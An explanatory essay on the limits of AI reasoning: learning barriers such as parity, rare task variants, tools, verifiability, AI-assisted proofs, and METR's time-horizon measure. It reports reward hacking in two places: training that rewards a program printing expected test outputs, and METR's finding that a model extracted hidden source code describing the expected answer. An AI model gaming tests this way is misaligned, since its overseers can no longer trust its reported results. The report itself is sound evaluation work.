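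The barrier also applies to tasks that look more like ordinary reasoning. One such task is to decide whether two railway stations are connected, given a jumbled list of the links between stations. The links form either one loop of 2n stations or two separate loops of n. No set of n − 1 links gives any clue to the answer, so the globality is at least n. A network with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for loops of seven or more stations in 100,000 training steps. Abbe and colleagues proved that, under some technical assumptions, a transformer can't efficiently learn a close variant by gradient descent, but their general claim remains a conjecture.

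### Training on the steps

Both obstacles disappear if the network learns to write down the running parity after each bit. For 1011, the running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means odd. Each depends only on the previous parity and the next bit, so the sensitivity and globality of each step are at most 2. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way, the range of weights that solved the task stayed wide even for strings of about 300 bits.

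Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied a harder version of the parity problem in which the network must also learn which bits count. If 32 of 64 bits count, there are about 1.8 billion billion possible subsets. Any two subsets have the same parity on exactly half of all strings, so the gradient of the error on final answers barely depends on which subset is right. They proved that methods relying on slightly inaccurate versions of this gradient need a very large number of steps.

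They then divided the task into parities of two values. The 32 bits form 16 pairs, the 16 results form 8 pairs, and so on until one answer remains. During training, the network received the correct parity of every pair. There are only 2,016 ways to choose two bits from 64, and the parity of the right pair always matches the target, while the parity of any other pair matches it half the time. In theory, a single parameter update is enough to learn all the steps.

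In an experiment with 100,000 examples, a network trained only on final answers never did better than guessing. Training on the intermediate values also failed when the network had to build on its own early, mostly wrong values, because the later steps had nothing useful to learn from. The network solved the task when the trainers supplied the correct earlier values, or when a filter held back the later steps until the earlier ones worked.

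This obstacle comes from the learning method, not the task. Each example gives an equation about which bits count, so standard algebra can find the subset from little more than 64 examples. Kim and Suzuki's negative result is therefore much narrower than van Rooij and colleagues' claim that no fast method can learn to behave like a human.

The remedy also requires someone to know the right steps. Abbe and colleagues proved that for their railway variant, giving the network space to write doesn't help if the training doesn't guide what it writes. Even a network trained on the right steps may learn them too narrowly. One learned to trace routes of 6 links perfectly but failed on routes of 12. Abbe and colleagues improved generalisation to longer problems by making the network ignore everything it had written except the latest state. Networks trained on parities of up to 30 bits could then handle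 50 to 55 bits.

These results describe networks that start from random weights. A modern language model has already been trained on many worked solutions, so it rarely has to learn the intermediate steps from final answers alone. Reinforcement learning can then make the model write useful steps more often, if it already sometimes writes them. The barrier therefore matters most for tasks whose intermediate steps nobody has written down.

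### Common and rare versions of the same task

A model may be able to represent and learn a task but have seen few examples of it in training. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". All 25 possible shifts have the same structure, but shift ciphers on the internet mostly use 1, 3 and 13. Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers and jokes.

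GPT-4 decoded 82% of shift-cipher sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded at least half with a shift of 13 and under 3% with all remaining shifts. The prompt always named the shift and gave an example. A person who can decode shifts of 1 and 3 could easily decode a shift of 2, so the difficulty for AI varies here while the structural complexity stays the same. Renaming the actions in a planning puzzle has a similar effect.

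The model's accuracy depended on how likely the answer was as a piece of text. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a natural sentence, and 53% of the time when the result was an unlikely one.

This evidence is correlational, and the frequencies come from a public collection of web text rather than GPT-4's own training data. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) tests the idea more directly by inserting examples of special tasks into language models' training text at chosen frequencies. Larger models learned the rare tasks and smaller ones did not, so whether a task is too rare to learn from a given text depends partly on the model's size.

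Reasoning at length closes much of the gap. A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to use a long chain of thought. The model did about equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks. The gap returned when the tasks were harder, such as putting words in alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order when they all begin with the same letter. On shift ciphers, accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

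Rare tasks could also require more tokens even when accuracy was nearly the same. The model correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. Under a tight token limit, the rare version would have been more difficult.

More recently, *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on seven-letter words encoded with each of the 25 shifts. A model that knew only the three common shifts would score 12%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 98.4% at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-4o scored 79.5%, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.8%. The failure on uncommon shifts was clearly temporary, but the words were short and easy to predict, so frequency may still matter.

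### Which limits tools remove

A chain of thought makes a long calculation possible in principle, but models still make mistakes when carrying it out, as they did on the Tower of Hanoi. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models on parity, addition and two other simple tasks, with up to 500 items per instance. Success rates fell roughly exponentially as the instances grew, though larger models could handle longer ones. These were small open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, so their limits are well below those of the leading systems.

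Leading models have the same weakness when they can't run code. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested frontier models on circuits in which each step depends on earlier ones. Without tools, the model Sol solved all 10 circuits of depth 15 but only 1% of those of depth 255. When it could write and run a program, it solved 44 of 50 at depth 255, and four of the six failures were server errors. Running code removes both the fixed number of rounds and the need to copy out hundreds of results correctly, so a system with code can also compute parity with the one-line program.

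Tools can also make up for unfamiliarity. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models 80 programming problems to solve in obscure languages such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in the obscure languages, even with the documentation in the prompt and, in some tests, feedback from running the code.

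Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the designers of these languages also made them awkward on purpose. The models did better on Befunge-98 than on Brainfuck, even though GitHub had only 86 projects tagged Befunge-98 and 2,028 tagged Brainfuck. A fair test of the effect of familiarity would need a rare language that is as convenient as Python.

The low scores also depended heavily on the set-up. In an early test on the EsoLang-Bench website, agents had interpreters for these languages, and the best score was 13.8%. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra) then let agents edit files, run any code and keep their work from one problem to the next. On four of the languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, according to *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026). For Brainfuck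 and Befunge-98, these agents often wrote Python programs that generated the code.

The strongest agents turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. But Kimi K2.5 solved only 11.3% with the same kind of tools, so a model has to be good enough to think of such a method and make it work. The method also depends on exact rules and an interpreter that immediately shows whether a program runs, both of which an unfamiliar legal system, for example, lacks.

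Models that can run code still face the limits of computational complexity. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), models wrote programs to count structures in grids, such as the ways of pairing up neighbouring points. One model was right 93% of the time when given diagrams and 96% when given text. These grids were small enough that it hardly mattered whether the program used a clever algorithm or listed every possibility, but on much larger grids the choice of algorithm was decisive.

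An interpreter does not correct a program that computes the wrong thing. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 54% of a set of algorithmic problems when a computer ran its code, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 78%. For four other models, between 56% and 82% of the failures when code was run came from programs that finished normally but gave a wrong answer.

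## Finding an answer versus checking it

When a program runs without errors but prints a wrong answer, the model that wrote it gets no signal to try again. If it could check the answer, it could discard the program and write another. A task's verifiability is how quickly, cheaply and reliably someone can check a proposed answer. Checking an answer can take far less effort than finding one, or far more.

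| Task | Finding an answer | Checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a Sudoku | Half an hour of trying digits | A minute to read the rows, columns and boxes |
| Adding two 900-digit numbers | One pass through the digits | Another pass through the digits |
| Writing an essay full of factual claims | An afternoon | Several days of looking things up |
| Proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli | A few seconds | Years of following people who eat it |

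The examples come from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) by the AI researcher Jason Wei, and the times are only rough illustrations. The complexity class NP formalizes the idea of quick checking, but it covers only problems whose answers a program can check, which excludes the diet example.

Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition maths problem at a glance, and with good test cases, anyone can check a program without reading it. Someone has to produce the key or the tests once, but after that each check takes almost no effort.

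### How cheap checking helps

A cheap check lets a system try many candidates and keep one that passes. Suppose a model's attempts at a problem are right 1 time in 1,000, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ᵏ

which is 63% for 1,000 attempts and 99.3% for 5,000. The check has to be very reliable, though. If it also passes 1% of wrong answers, 1,000 attempts will produce on average one right answer and ten wrong ones that pass, so an answer that passes is right only about 9% of the time.

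One problem given to Google's AlphaEvolve is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. The system can measure the size of each arrangement, so it can keep the best ones and look for improvements.

Checking also supplies a training signal. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of mostly human-written text, which Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* describes as a type of imitation. To turn it into a reasoning model, they give it problems to solve, with perhaps 16 attempts at each. A checker marks the attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the kind of text in the successful ones more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy, so it can learn methods that people have never used.

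This training works only if some attempts succeed. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but one that solves it 0.1% of the time has only a 1.6% chance. A checker therefore helps most with tasks the model already solves occasionally.

Training a system and searching for an answer require different kinds of check. Kim's *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems whose answers can be checked directly, such as a programming task with tests, from those where only related problems have known answers. Past competition problems with an answer key are good training material, but the key doesn't help a system search for the answer to a new problem.

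### The verifier's law

Wei's "verifier's law" states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task trainable:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
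- The result of the check closely tracks the solution's real quality.
- The check can rank solutions from better to worse.

The hexagon problem has all five. A programming task with only three test cases lacks the fourth, because a program that prints the three expected outputs will pass and training will reward it.

In *Verifiability* (November 2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument. He suggests that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could specify its steps, as in bookkeeping. In his view, the best predictor now is whether a system can practise the job, which requires that it can start again, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each.

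Wei supports his law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also notes that it would be hard for a benchmark without the first four properties to become popular. So there were few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, and AI might have made progress on those too. The law's second half is difficult to refute, since a defender can always say that an unsolved task will be solved later or is impossible. Wei does give a rough deadline for problems with all five properties, which he expects AI to solve within "the next few years" if they are solvable at all.

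More training on checkable tasks also did not bring a sudden jump in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen good arguments for expecting very fast progress, especially on easily verified programming tasks. By August, developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, and the time horizon on a set of mostly software tasks was doubling about every 135 days, which was faster than the 185 days in 2024, but not dramatically so.

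### Three short expressions

The mathematics of 2026 offers harder tests of whether verifiability predicts success. The Jacobian conjecture is about formulas that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It claims that if such a formula is reversible in a small region around every input, it is reversible everywhere. Alpöge's counterexample turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

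```
(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the input can't be determined from that output alone. Anyone can check the three calculations by hand. For the second input, for example, the last expression is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

The formula also has to be reversible around every input, which is true if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from its derivatives, is never zero. For this formula the determinant is always −2, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* verifies the counterexample with a few lines of code. Others checked it with proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used one called Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit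 Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and report that checks in another, Lean, appeared on the day of the announcement.

The ease of checking the formula doesn't explain how anyone found it. On his blog, What's new, Tao estimates that keeping the determinant constant means satisfying about 1,300 equations, while a general polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so three have 360. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² formulas, too many to try at any checking speed.

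Mathematicians later found a simpler idea behind the formula. Multiplying a linear factor by a quadratic factor gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear factor, with the other two making up the quadratic. Three inputs therefore give the same output. Tao reconstructs the counterexample by restricting this multiplication to a carefully chosen set of inputs. A solver who started from this idea would have had far fewer formulas to consider, so perhaps the main obstacle for 87 years was that nobody had thought of this idea.

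If the conjecture had been true, the answer would probably have been much harder to check. A proof would have had to cover every possible formula, and Aragon's *One Tiny Map* mentions a long history of failed proofs and famous retractions. How hard an open question's answer is to check can therefore depend on what the answer is, which a forecaster doesn't know. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

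### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, describes where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. The hypothesis is true, so settling it took a proof, and proofs can be very slow to check. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong.

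When Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026, he had a written version of more than 250,000 pages. A referee who read a page every ten minutes, 40 hours a week, would need about 20 years to finish. He published only the Lean version, which had 17 million lines. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80.

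Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after people had established four things:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one.
- The proof doesn't exploit a flaw in Lean. Several checkers, written independently in different programming languages, accepted it.

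Computers can't settle the first point. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that a person has to read the twenty or so lines that state the theorems and decide whether they mean what mathematicians mean. That is still far less reading than 17 million lines.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed all his checks the following day. It was more than 200 times shorter than the proof from five days earlier, so the length of a proof is not a property of the theorem. The length of the *shortest* proof would be, at least for a fixed set of rules and earlier results, but nobody knows what it is. A published proof gives only an upper limit on that length, much as the best-known algorithm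 gives only an upper limit on the running time a problem requires.

Even the shorter proof isn't easy to understand. Sernau's team also released a more readable edition, about four times as long. Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long in its second draft and still relied on 13 hypotheses it didn't prove. Lean can check that the theorem is true, but not whether an explanation is good.

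Easy checking also requires someone to write the proof in a formal language first, which can cause delays. In September 2026, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster published three results about the equations of fluid flow but held back another because its Lean verification was unfinished (Computational Complexity, 2026).

### What would have ranked these problems correctly?

AI helped settle the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis within four months of each other, after they had stood for 87 and 167 years respectively. A forecaster who ranked open problems by how long people had failed to solve them would have expected both to stay open for a long time.

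The size of the answer would not have been a better guide. One answer fits on a postcard, and the other first appeared as 17 million lines of code. Nobody could have known either size in advance anyway.

Judging by verifiability, one would correctly count both problems among those AI might solve, but couldn't predict which it would solve first, or when. Lean could also check a proof about P versus NP, which remains open. These two problems are also famous partly because AI solved them, so they can't show how often AI solves checkable problems. To find out, someone would have to list such problems in advance and count how many AI solves each year.

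The Riemann hypothesis also lacks Wei's fifth property, because a complete proof either passes or fails. Lean can partly make up for this by checking each intermediate result separately, so a solver can find out early that a step is wrong. Kim points out more generally that an agent can benefit from creating checks for parts of a problem as it works.

Some of the search could not be checked, however, because Lean can't test whether an analogy is promising. Alpöge chose which earlier argument to imitate and guided the work towards a suitable setting before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. But AI doesn't always need this much guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each.

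### Will hard-to-check tasks catch up?

Wei and Karpathy both expect AI to be much better at checkable tasks than at others. Karpathy's reason is that a system can't practise creative or strategic tasks the way it can practise checkable ones, so for those it has to rely on imitating people or on skills that carry over from other training.

AI research provides some evidence for this view. In the benchmark CORE-Bench, a model must rerun a published paper's code and reproduce its results, so its answers can be checked against a known target. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. By contrast, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that models were still weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows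 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to keep the work that is essential but hard to formalise, even if AI takes over everything people can specify as a task. He adds that real scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect. If so, an AI system can't learn quickly from the most important reward, because it arrives too late.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that this confuses being worse at something with improving slowly. He argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks. Verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work but take longer, and skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. His evidence includes:

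- **Philosophical arguments.** In a benchmark called LMCA, experts and models score more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. The models' scores have moved steadily closer to the experts', and on the trend since 2023 they would match human experts in the first half of 2028.
- **Research taste.** Models design experiments to improve an AI system, and the better ones reach the same performance with less computation. Progress sped up around the start of 2026.
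- **Legal work.** On a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.
- **Books.** AI wrote more than a quarter of the text in about 20% of books in 2026, and those books earned about 10% of revenue.

This is good evidence against the claim that AI improves only where checking takes little effort, but some of it is weaker than it looks. Scores on the legal benchmark started at zero, so they could only rise. Book sales depend on price and marketing as well as quality. Todd can chart progress only where someone has found a way to measure it, so his list would leave out any work whose quality nobody can measure, whether or not AI is getting better at it.

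The same limitation partly supports Todd's case. The experts who scored the philosophical arguments produced something like an answer key, which developers can reuse. If people can make such keys for many other kinds of judgement, tasks that are hard to check today may become easier to check. But each key would be only as good as the experts who made it, so matching it wouldn't show that a model could surpass them.

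The two sides agree that AI is behind on hard-to-check tasks, so the main question is whether the lag will grow. Suppose it is two years today. If AI improves equally fast at both kinds of task, the lag will still be two years in 2030. If it improves half as fast at the hard-to-check ones, the lag will be four years. We can't tell which will happen by measuring the lag today, because it is two years in both cases.

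Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. These are among the hardest to check of the tasks he discusses, so his own reading of the evidence allows for a growing lag on hard-to-check tasks.

Even if AI's research judgement improves much more slowly than its other research skills, this might delay its progress by only a year or two. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models AI research as depending partly on judging whether a gain in test scores will be valuable in the real world. The model predicts that AI will outperform top experts in June 2027 if this judgement improves as fast as other research skills, and in February 2029 if it improves one-sixth as fast. The slower rate is an assumption, and nobody has yet measured the true one.

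## Task length as a measure of difficulty

To predict when AI systems will solve a task, forecasters need a scale of difficulty that extends beyond what current systems can do. The most widely used scale is human time, or how long a skilled person takes to complete the task. Testers can measure it before any AI system attempts the task, and it has a familiar unit, which the ECI and most demand ratings lack.

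METR uses how long tasks take humans to calculate an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the system has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. The measure has become influential. Transformer's critique *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project's forecasters called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

### How METR calculates a time horizon

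METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Collect self-contained tasks with clear goals, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Pay skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, and time them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally work with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to unusually long times.
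3. Run an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and record its successes and failures. Reviewers check any runs in which the agent may have cheated.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from human time.
5. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve in step 4 has the formula

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

This resembles the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. If human time is in minutes, a is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. At a 50% chance of success the log-odds are 0, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes.

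Suppose an agent has a = 4.2 and b = 0.7.

| Human time | Log-odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | +2.8 | 94% |
| 16 minutes | +1.4 | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | −1.4 | 20% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | −2.8 | 6% |

The agent's 50% horizon is 64 minutes and its 80% horizon is 16 minutes. Going from a 50% to an 80% chance of success raises the log-odds from 0 to about 1.4. Each halving of the human time adds 0.7, so this takes two halvings. If each halving added only 0.35, it would take four, and the 80% horizon would be a sixteenth of the 50% horizon.

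The 50% figure is an average over many tasks of the same length, some of which an agent always solves and some of which it never solves. The 80% horizon is less reliable than it looks because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), a note for METR, that the best-fitting curve becomes flatter if an agent improves only on the longest tasks. This can lower the agent's 80% horizon even though the agent is no worse at short tasks.

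The same curve would put the example agent's 99% horizon at about 40 seconds, but METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Kwa estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of the tasks. If mistakes in the instructions made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could score above 98%, so every agent's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

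### What length stands for

METR describes the time horizon as a measure of how difficult a task is. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours, because the calculation doesn't include how long the agent takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The time a person needs for a task is different from both its difficulty, in the sense of a failure rate, and its structural complexity. A programmer might spend two hours making forty small changes, each dependent on the one before, or two hours working out why a single line fails. Both count as two-hour tasks, although the first takes long because it has many parts and the second because people find it hard.

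METR requires each task to be a coherent piece of work that people can't easily split into independent pieces. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. Searching ten million words for one fact isn't a long task either, since many people could each search a part. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

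This rule prevents testers from making tasks longer by adding more of the same, but it also means that a task's length can stay the same while the chance of failing it rises. An agent that gets each maths problem right 99% of the time, independently, would get all thousand right about once in 23,000 attempts. The batch is extremely difficult if judged by its failure rate, but its length under METR's rule is still one hour.

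Whether a task splits into independent pieces can also depend on what the solver knows. For most people, listing a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi is one very long task. Anyone who knows the binary rule can work out each move from its number alone, so for them it is a very short task repeated a million times.

The time a task takes depends on who does it, as difficulty does. METR's participants are new to each project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. If no person has completed a task, there are no successful attempts to average, so the method can't place the Jacobian conjecture or the Riemann hypothesis on its scale, although AI helped to settle both.

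### The trend since 2019

The first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. The revised version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), put that of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, slightly more than tripling each year.

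In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares the old and new estimates, given here in minutes with confidence intervals.

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
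| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

METR corrected a statistical mistake that March, so its later figures for these models are slightly different.

The new tasks tended to lower the estimates for old models and raise them for recent ones, which made progress look faster. Among models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161), which raises the horizon's yearly growth from almost fivefold to sevenfold. Among models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones, so the measured speed of AI progress depends partly on which tasks METR included.

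The software that runs the agents also affects the measured horizon. When METR changed this software but kept the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Both changes are well within the confidence intervals, but they are larger than many of the gaps between rival models that receive news coverage.

By early 2026 the tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model failed few tasks, and it takes failures as well as successes to fix the point where a curve crosses 50%. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

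Cheating also makes a model's horizon harder to measure. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. Counting them as successes includes tasks the model didn't solve in the intended way, while counting them as failures excludes tasks it might have been able to solve without cheating.

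*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results for METR in November. According to Newsroom America, the update added more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time was about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year.

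### Equal multiples are not equal gains

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, whether the doubling is from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's public results for 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a curve, f, that can bend but never slope downwards:

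log-odds of success = a − b × f(log₂(human time))

Each system has its own a, but all of them share the same b and the same curve, so the curve converts human time into AI difficulty. In a fuller version of the model, each task also has its own difficulty, which can be above or below what its length suggests, and groups of related tasks can be harder or easier than usual.

Across the suite, the time a task took humans predicted its difficulty for AI systems well, and most of the curve was close to a straight line. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, however, the curve was nearly flat, so on average a 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI systems than a 3-minute one.

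The straight-line formula can be badly wrong in this range. With the illustrative slope of 0.7, it implies that an agent with an 80% chance of completing a 2-minute task has a 21% chance of completing a 30-minute one. If the curve were flat, the two chances would be almost the same.

A flat stretch also means that a small gain in ability can greatly increase the horizon. If a system succeeds slightly less than half the time on tasks of every length from 2 to 30 minutes, its 50% horizon is about 2 minutes. If a small improvement raises its success rate to slightly more than half throughout this range, its horizon rises fifteenfold, to about 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

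A flexible curve can fit any set of results more closely than a straight line, even if its bends only reflect noise. To rule this out, Nguyen and Fithian sorted the tasks into 79 families of similar tasks, then divided the families into five groups. They fitted the curve to four groups at a time and used it to predict the results in the fifth. Both versions of their model predicted better than a straight line with a shared slope on all 12 accuracy measures they tried. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from combining results across systems.

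The improvement was greatest for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the curve and the straight line gave almost the same predictions, so the finding changes estimates of past progress more than it changes the latest figures.

The cause of the flat stretch is unclear. Something other than length may determine which of these tasks are hard for AI, and a forecaster who identified it could predict success better. Alternatively, human time might be about as good a predictor as anyone will find for such tasks.

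Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each system an ability score that doesn't involve minutes. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores were almost identical to METR's numbers (R² = 0.996), and the match was closer than with their own improved time horizons. METR's chart may therefore record ability at software tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that METR's numbers have grown exponentially.

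The shape of the curve could matter again as horizons get longer. METR's public data included no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the curve stays linear beyond that. If it flattens between a week and three months, a small improvement in AI could raise the horizon from a week to three months, whereas if it steepens, a large improvement might barely raise the horizon.

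Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, a known problem with the ECI. Minutes are equal units of human time, but lengthening tasks by the same number of minutes, or by the same factor, need not require the same increase in AI capability.

### How horizons vary with the kind of work

Software makes up most of METR's tasks. A follow-up study, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), adapted the method to benchmarks with less detailed records, including tests of self-driving and of operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons varied enormously.

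Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor vision, so a model with a two-hour horizon for software would have one of one to three minutes for computer use. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

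Task length can predict success well even when the horizon is short. Success at computer use might start lower but still fall steadily as tasks get longer. Length would then rank those tasks correctly by difficulty, and a forecaster would need only a different conversion from length to success rate for each kind of work. For some tasks, though, length hardly predicts success.

One such case is answering questions about videos. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on these tasks, and questioned whether the time horizon was a sound measure for them. The correlation is probably low because a person has to watch all of an hour-long video even if the question is about something obvious in one scene. The human time then mostly reflects the length of the video rather than the difficulty of the question.

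SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of freelance software jobs, is more puzzling because it covers the kind of work where task length predicts success well in METR's tests. Longer jobs should pay more, but Kwa notes that a job's pay didn't correlate with a model's success rate, and doesn't know why. Pay may be a bad measure of time, since clients also pay more for urgent or unpopular work. The result is therefore weaker evidence against using human time to measure difficulty than the same result would be from a benchmark that timed people.

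The most important exception for forecasts about the economy comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), in which Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues use thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that human time predicted AI success poorly across this broad range of tasks.

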